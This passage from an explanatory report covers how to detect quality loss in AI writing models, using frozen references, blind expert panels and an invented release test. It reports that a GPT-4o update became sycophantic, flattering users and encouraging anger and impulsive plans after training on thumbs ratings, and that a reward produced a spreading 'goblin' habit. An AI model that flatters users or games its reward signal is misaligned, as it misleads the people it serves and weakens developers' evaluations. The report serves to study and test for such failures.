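The study has important limits. The vote records contain no prompts or answers, so people may have started to ask harder questions in ways the study's categories missed. The records identify voters by network address, which several people can share. The votes also cover every kind of request. They can't show whether voters expected more, looked more closely or had grown tired of certain phrases.

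Most importantly, the data end in August 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.2. The study shows that rising standards can make an unchanged model look worse, but not how much they contributed to the complaints of 2026.

### How frozen references remove the drift

A *frozen reference* is an unchanged model or text that people judge again in every round. If readers become harsher, its score falls too, and a developer can subtract that fall from the change in any other score:

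real change = (new version now − old version then) − (reference now − reference then)

The Arena researchers tested this on 18 fixed models with many votes. For each model, they used only pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher voters had become, then subtracted that estimate from the rise in "both are bad" votes on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, these votes rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was statistically significant for 17 of the 18 models. Tracking each model separately would therefore have made 17 unchanged models appear to get worse. The correction reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, or by about 86%.

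Stored answers to stored prompts make a stricter reference than a fixed model, which still receives new prompts. They also remain available after a company withdraws a model. Parikh points out that withdrawn models are already unavailable through commercial services. If the old version's own answers are the reference, the formula reduces to having the same readers compare the two versions in the same period.

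Researchers can also run an old model again to check the test itself. In 2026, Rudnicka and Juzek generated new texts with Mistral-7B, one of the models in the 2024 collection. The new texts were close in style to the original ones, so the gap between model generations probably didn't come from a change in their set-up.

The correction removes only the drift that affects the reference and the new version equally. Suppose readers have grown tired of a certain sentence pattern, and the new version uses it ten times as often as the reference. The reference's score will hardly fall, so the corrected score will show the readers' irritation as a decline in the model. In one sense that is correct, because today's readers do like the new version less, but readers who had never seen the pattern might not. References in several styles, including passages written by people, would help to distinguish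 a decline in the model from a change in readers' tastes.

Some drift is also informative. If people now need more from a model, a measure of their satisfaction should reflect that. The Arena researchers therefore recommend reporting a corrected score alongside the current one.

### Why paired comparisons are safer than ratings

When a reader chooses between two versions in one sitting, the choice depends on which answer is better. If the reader's minimum standard rises, it rises for both versions, so it shouldn't change the winner. This fits the Arena data for 2024, in which rejections rose and preferences stayed flat.

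The drift can still affect Arena's ratings, because Arena counts "both are bad" votes as ties. Suppose two models stay the same, and the stronger one wins two thirds of the decisive votes (those that name a winner). If decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of the total, about the size of the shift in 2024, the stronger model's overall score drops from 61.7% to 59.3% and its lead shrinks from about 83 rating points to 66, although nobody's preference has changed. A developer can avoid this by calculating the preference from decisive votes alone and reporting the share of "both are bad" votes separately.

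Ratings of single answers lack this protection. In each of the table's four invented cases, readers rejected 15% of the old version's answers last year and 25% of the new version's this year.

| | Old version, last year | Old version, judged again this year | New version, this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the readers changed | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Only the model got worse | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Both | 15% | 21% | 25% |
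| The model improved, but standards rose faster | 15% | 30% | 25% |

The first and last columns are the same in every row, so ratings from different dates can't show whether the model got worse, but the middle column can. In the third row, stricter readers account for 6 points of the 10-point rise and a weaker model accounts for the other 4, so users are right to complain, although they have also become harder to please. In the fourth row, users complain even though the model has improved.

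The third row may describe GPT-5.2. Its users had probably become more demanding, but that can't easily explain why Altman admitted the fault, or why the model ranks below GPT-4.5 for creative writing on Arena, where voters compare models with each other. For AI models in general, the fourth row looks more likely than Friedman's account, because recent models hold the top places in that ranking. But most Arena voters are general readers, and Chakrabarty and colleagues found that such readers and trained writers can prefer opposite texts. Friedman could still be right about qualities that only skilled readers notice. Nobody has published a blind comparison in which such readers judge models from 2024 against models from late 2026.

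## How can the methods be combined to test a new model before release?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of changes that passed their checks but later drew complaints from users. These accounts show where a release test needs to be stronger.

### Failures that the companies have documented

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had generally looked good, and so had the A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted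 the users' reactions.

The A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed because OpenAI had trained the model to do well on part of what the test measured. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI's A/B tests also count.

Before the withdrawal, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. This removed much of the harm, so the sycophancy was at least partly a change in the model's default behavior. OpenAI also added a sycophancy test, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to block launches over faults in personality or reliability, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. OpenAI did not mention prose in this promise, and later that year it released GPT-5.2, whose writing Altman came to regret.

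Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three faults in how the company ran its models. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. The trained model had not changed, so the decline was not erosion.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averaging would also have made the decline harder to see, because the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. If those answers scored 20 points lower, the average would have dropped by 0.16 points at first and 3.2 points at the peak. Yet about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic has since built more sensitive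 evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

The complaints about Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026 also came from changes to the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three causes: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a system prompt that limited the length of answers. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only when Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed the prompt's lines one at a time. Programmers who accessed the models directly were unaffected, so an outside researcher testing them that way would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and releases risky changes gradually.

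OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a change that did come from training: the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI looked for verbal habits because users had complained of an overfamiliar tone, and it checked this word because a researcher had happened to notice it. The main cause was a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to give answers higher scores if they mentioned goblins or similar creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

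The habit spread to answers written without that personality, and creature words appeared in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered its training data and built tools for auditing a model's behaviour, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. Routinely comparing word frequencies in two versions' answers could have revealed the change, even if nobody knew which word to look for.

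### Which method detects which loss?

No single method for detecting erosion would have caught all these failures. Similarly, in the study by Pandey that Bajaj cites, no standard metric detected more than two of seven kinds of failure in AI agents.

| Loss | Diversity metrics | Base model or earlier version | Elicitation | Blind experts | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sameness | Yes | Yes, with metrics | Shows if a prompt reverses it | Only if they compare sets | No |
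| Poorer prose | Only repeated wording | Yes, with expert readers | Shows if a prompt reverses it | Yes | Partly, as voters may like it |
| Lost coherence over length | No | Yes, with patient readers | Shows if a prompt reverses it | Yes, but slowly | Only if voters read to the end |
| Lost steerability | Only for requests for variety | Yes, with elicitation | Yes | Only if prompts ask for other styles | Rarely |

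A tester needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, because otherwise they can't distinguish a loss from a weakness the model always had. A developer also has to run the tests through the finished product, because a fault in how the model is served can affect any row of the table.

### An invented release test

All results in the following example are invented. A developer has a candidate to replace the current version of a model. Before anyone reads the candidate's answers, the developer chooses 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for stories and speeches, and writes down the limits the candidate must meet.

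Each version answers every prompt 20 times at the same settings, for 4,000 answers in total. A program discards unusable answers, groups the rest by kind and calculates the chance that two answers to the same prompt are the same kind. To learn how much this figure varies by luck, the developer samples the current version twice. If the two runs differ by only a point or two, a limit of 5 points is safe.

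The developer then repeats the prompts with a request for varied answers, and again with a style instruction, such as to write an unrhymed poem. These runs test whether the candidate can still depart from its default.

Next, 40 experts each make ten blind comparisons between the two versions, using the first four answers to each prompt. The margin of error for these 400 comparisons is about 7 points, allowing for the correlation between one expert's choices. The developer will hold the candidate back if it wins less than 43% of comparisons and clear it if it wins at least 47%. Anything in between requires more experts, because a 45% result could come from a tie or from a 60–40 loss.

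Each expert also makes ten comparisons between the candidate and a frozen reference, here stored answers from a popular release two years earlier. These comparisons help detect small losses that add up across releases. If each of five successive releases won 47% of comparisons against the one before it, all five would pass, yet the original version would beat the last one about 65% of the time.

| | Current version | Candidate | Candidate's limit | Verdict |
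|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model's preference | 42% | 58% | none | better |
| Chance that two answers are of the same kind | 30% | 45% | at most 35% | fails |
| The same, after a request for variety | 18% | 21% | at most 23% | passes |
| Follows a style instruction | 88% | 86% | at least 83% | passes |
| Experts' preference | 60% | 40% | at least 43% | fails |
| Experts' preference over the frozen reference | 51% (last round) | 41% | at least 43% | fails |

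A developer who relied on the judge model would release the candidate. Under the limits set beforehand, the developer holds it back.

The reference also helps check whether readers' tastes have changed since the last round. If the current version beats the reference 51% of the time and the candidate beats the current version 40% of the time, the candidate should beat the reference about 41% of the time, which it does. A much lower figure would suggest that tastes had changed.

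A request for variety removes most of the added sameness, so the developer may be able to fix that fault with a line in the system prompt. That line would need its own tests, since a single instruction about length made Claude Code worse at coding. To address the weaker prose, a few experts could spend a day with each version looking for a general prompt that improves its writing, and the panel could then compare the results on new requests. If the candidate still wins only about 40% of comparisons, the developer should find the last training checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the decline and resume training from it. In the meantime, the developer could use the candidate for code and the current version for writing.

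Some failures will be false alarms. If a harmless candidate had a 2.5% chance of failing each of the five limits, and the errors were independent, about 12% of harmless candidates would fail at least one. When a candidate narrowly fails a single measure, testers should therefore repeat the test with new prompts.

Coherence needs a separate test because these answers are too short to test it. Each version could write ten stories of 20,000 words, and editors who don't know which version wrote which could count the contradictions. Reading all 20 stories once takes about 27 hours. If the editors found 20 contradictions in the current version's stories and 40 in the candidate's, the difference would probably not be due to chance, unless one or two bad stories accounted for most of it.

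A developer may also accept a loss in return for a gain. In October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, briefer and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's metrics. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2. OpenAI published these losses, but its release note included no comparative results for the reduction in flattery. Without those results, outsiders can't tell whether the gain justified the losses.

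### Keeping the measures honest

A measure is less informative once a developer has trained on it, as happened with the thumbs ratings. The developer should therefore keep the prompts, the experts' verdicts and the answers written for the test out of the training data. The answers are included because the goblin habit spread partly through model-written text that was reused as training examples. The panel should also exclude people who write or rate training data for the developer, because they may prefer the style they helped to teach.

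Using a test to choose between checkpoints also makes it less reliable, because the winner's result is partly luck, as in private testing on Arena. With ten equally good candidates and a margin of error of 7 points, the winner will on average look about 5 points better than it is. The developer should therefore confirm the choice with prompts and readers that were not used to make it.

If a judge model supplied the reward during training, the release test needs a judge from a different model family. LongWriter-Zero's own benchmark used a judge from the same family as its reward model. Even judges from different families make many of the same errors, so the new judge's scores still need to be checked against the experts' verdicts.

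Any fixed set of prompts eventually leaks or shapes the developer's decisions, but replacing the whole set would make rounds hard to compare. Replacing a quarter of the prompts each round is a reasonable compromise. If the candidate beats the current version on the old prompts but not on the new ones, the old ones have probably influenced its training. The same rotation works for readers. If new readers disagree sharply with returning ones, the panel may have grown used to a style.

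Users' complaints are a good source of new prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document, has a section on performance in cases that users flagged. Complaints are less useful for tracking quality over time, because people rate single answers more harshly as their standards rise. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* recommends recording the date of every rating so that later readers can correct for this change.

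### Objections

The hypothetical test needs 800 expert comparisons. At the $7.50 Chakrabarty and colleagues paid for each, these would cost $6,000, plus the cost of recruiting the panel and reading the long stories. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so the comparisons for all five would have cost about $30,000. That is a small sum for a large company, though panels of lawyers or doctors would cost more. No developer could convene a panel for every small change to a system prompt, but automated metrics can cover those changes, and the developer can call in experts when a metric moves.

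Expert comparisons delay a release, but a standing panel could finish them within days, since twenty comparisons at ten minutes each take an expert about three and a half hours. Finding a fault after release can take longer. Anthropic began to investigate the 2026 complaints in early March and fixed the last of the three problems on 20 April. The delay matters most when a rival is about to launch. The developer is also most tempted to reinterpret a bad result then, so it should set the limits in advance. A gradual release can reduce the delay, but the first users bear some of the risk.

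OpenAI's expert testers were right about GPT-4o, but one correct hunch doesn't show that hunches are reliable. OpenAI does not report how often testers disliked an update that turned out to be fine, and some of the GPT-4o testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. A blind panel would at least have measured their unease, so that OpenAI could weigh it against the A/B result.

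OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that "a single default can't capture every preference". If poets prefer the current version and speechwriters prefer the candidate, statistics can't determine whose preference matters more, so the developer has to decide.

When a company withdraws an old model, outsiders can no longer run it to compare it with a new one. The developer can keep the parameters privately, and anyone can keep the answers. The 2,000 answers from one version, at 500 words each, take up about 6 megabytes. Because the prompts rotate, testers should also collect the old model's answers to several hundred reserve prompts before it is withdrawn. Testers can then use the stored answers to detect a decline years later. But stored answers can't show how well the old model would have responded to a better prompt, so a full test for a lost ability requires a working copy of that model.
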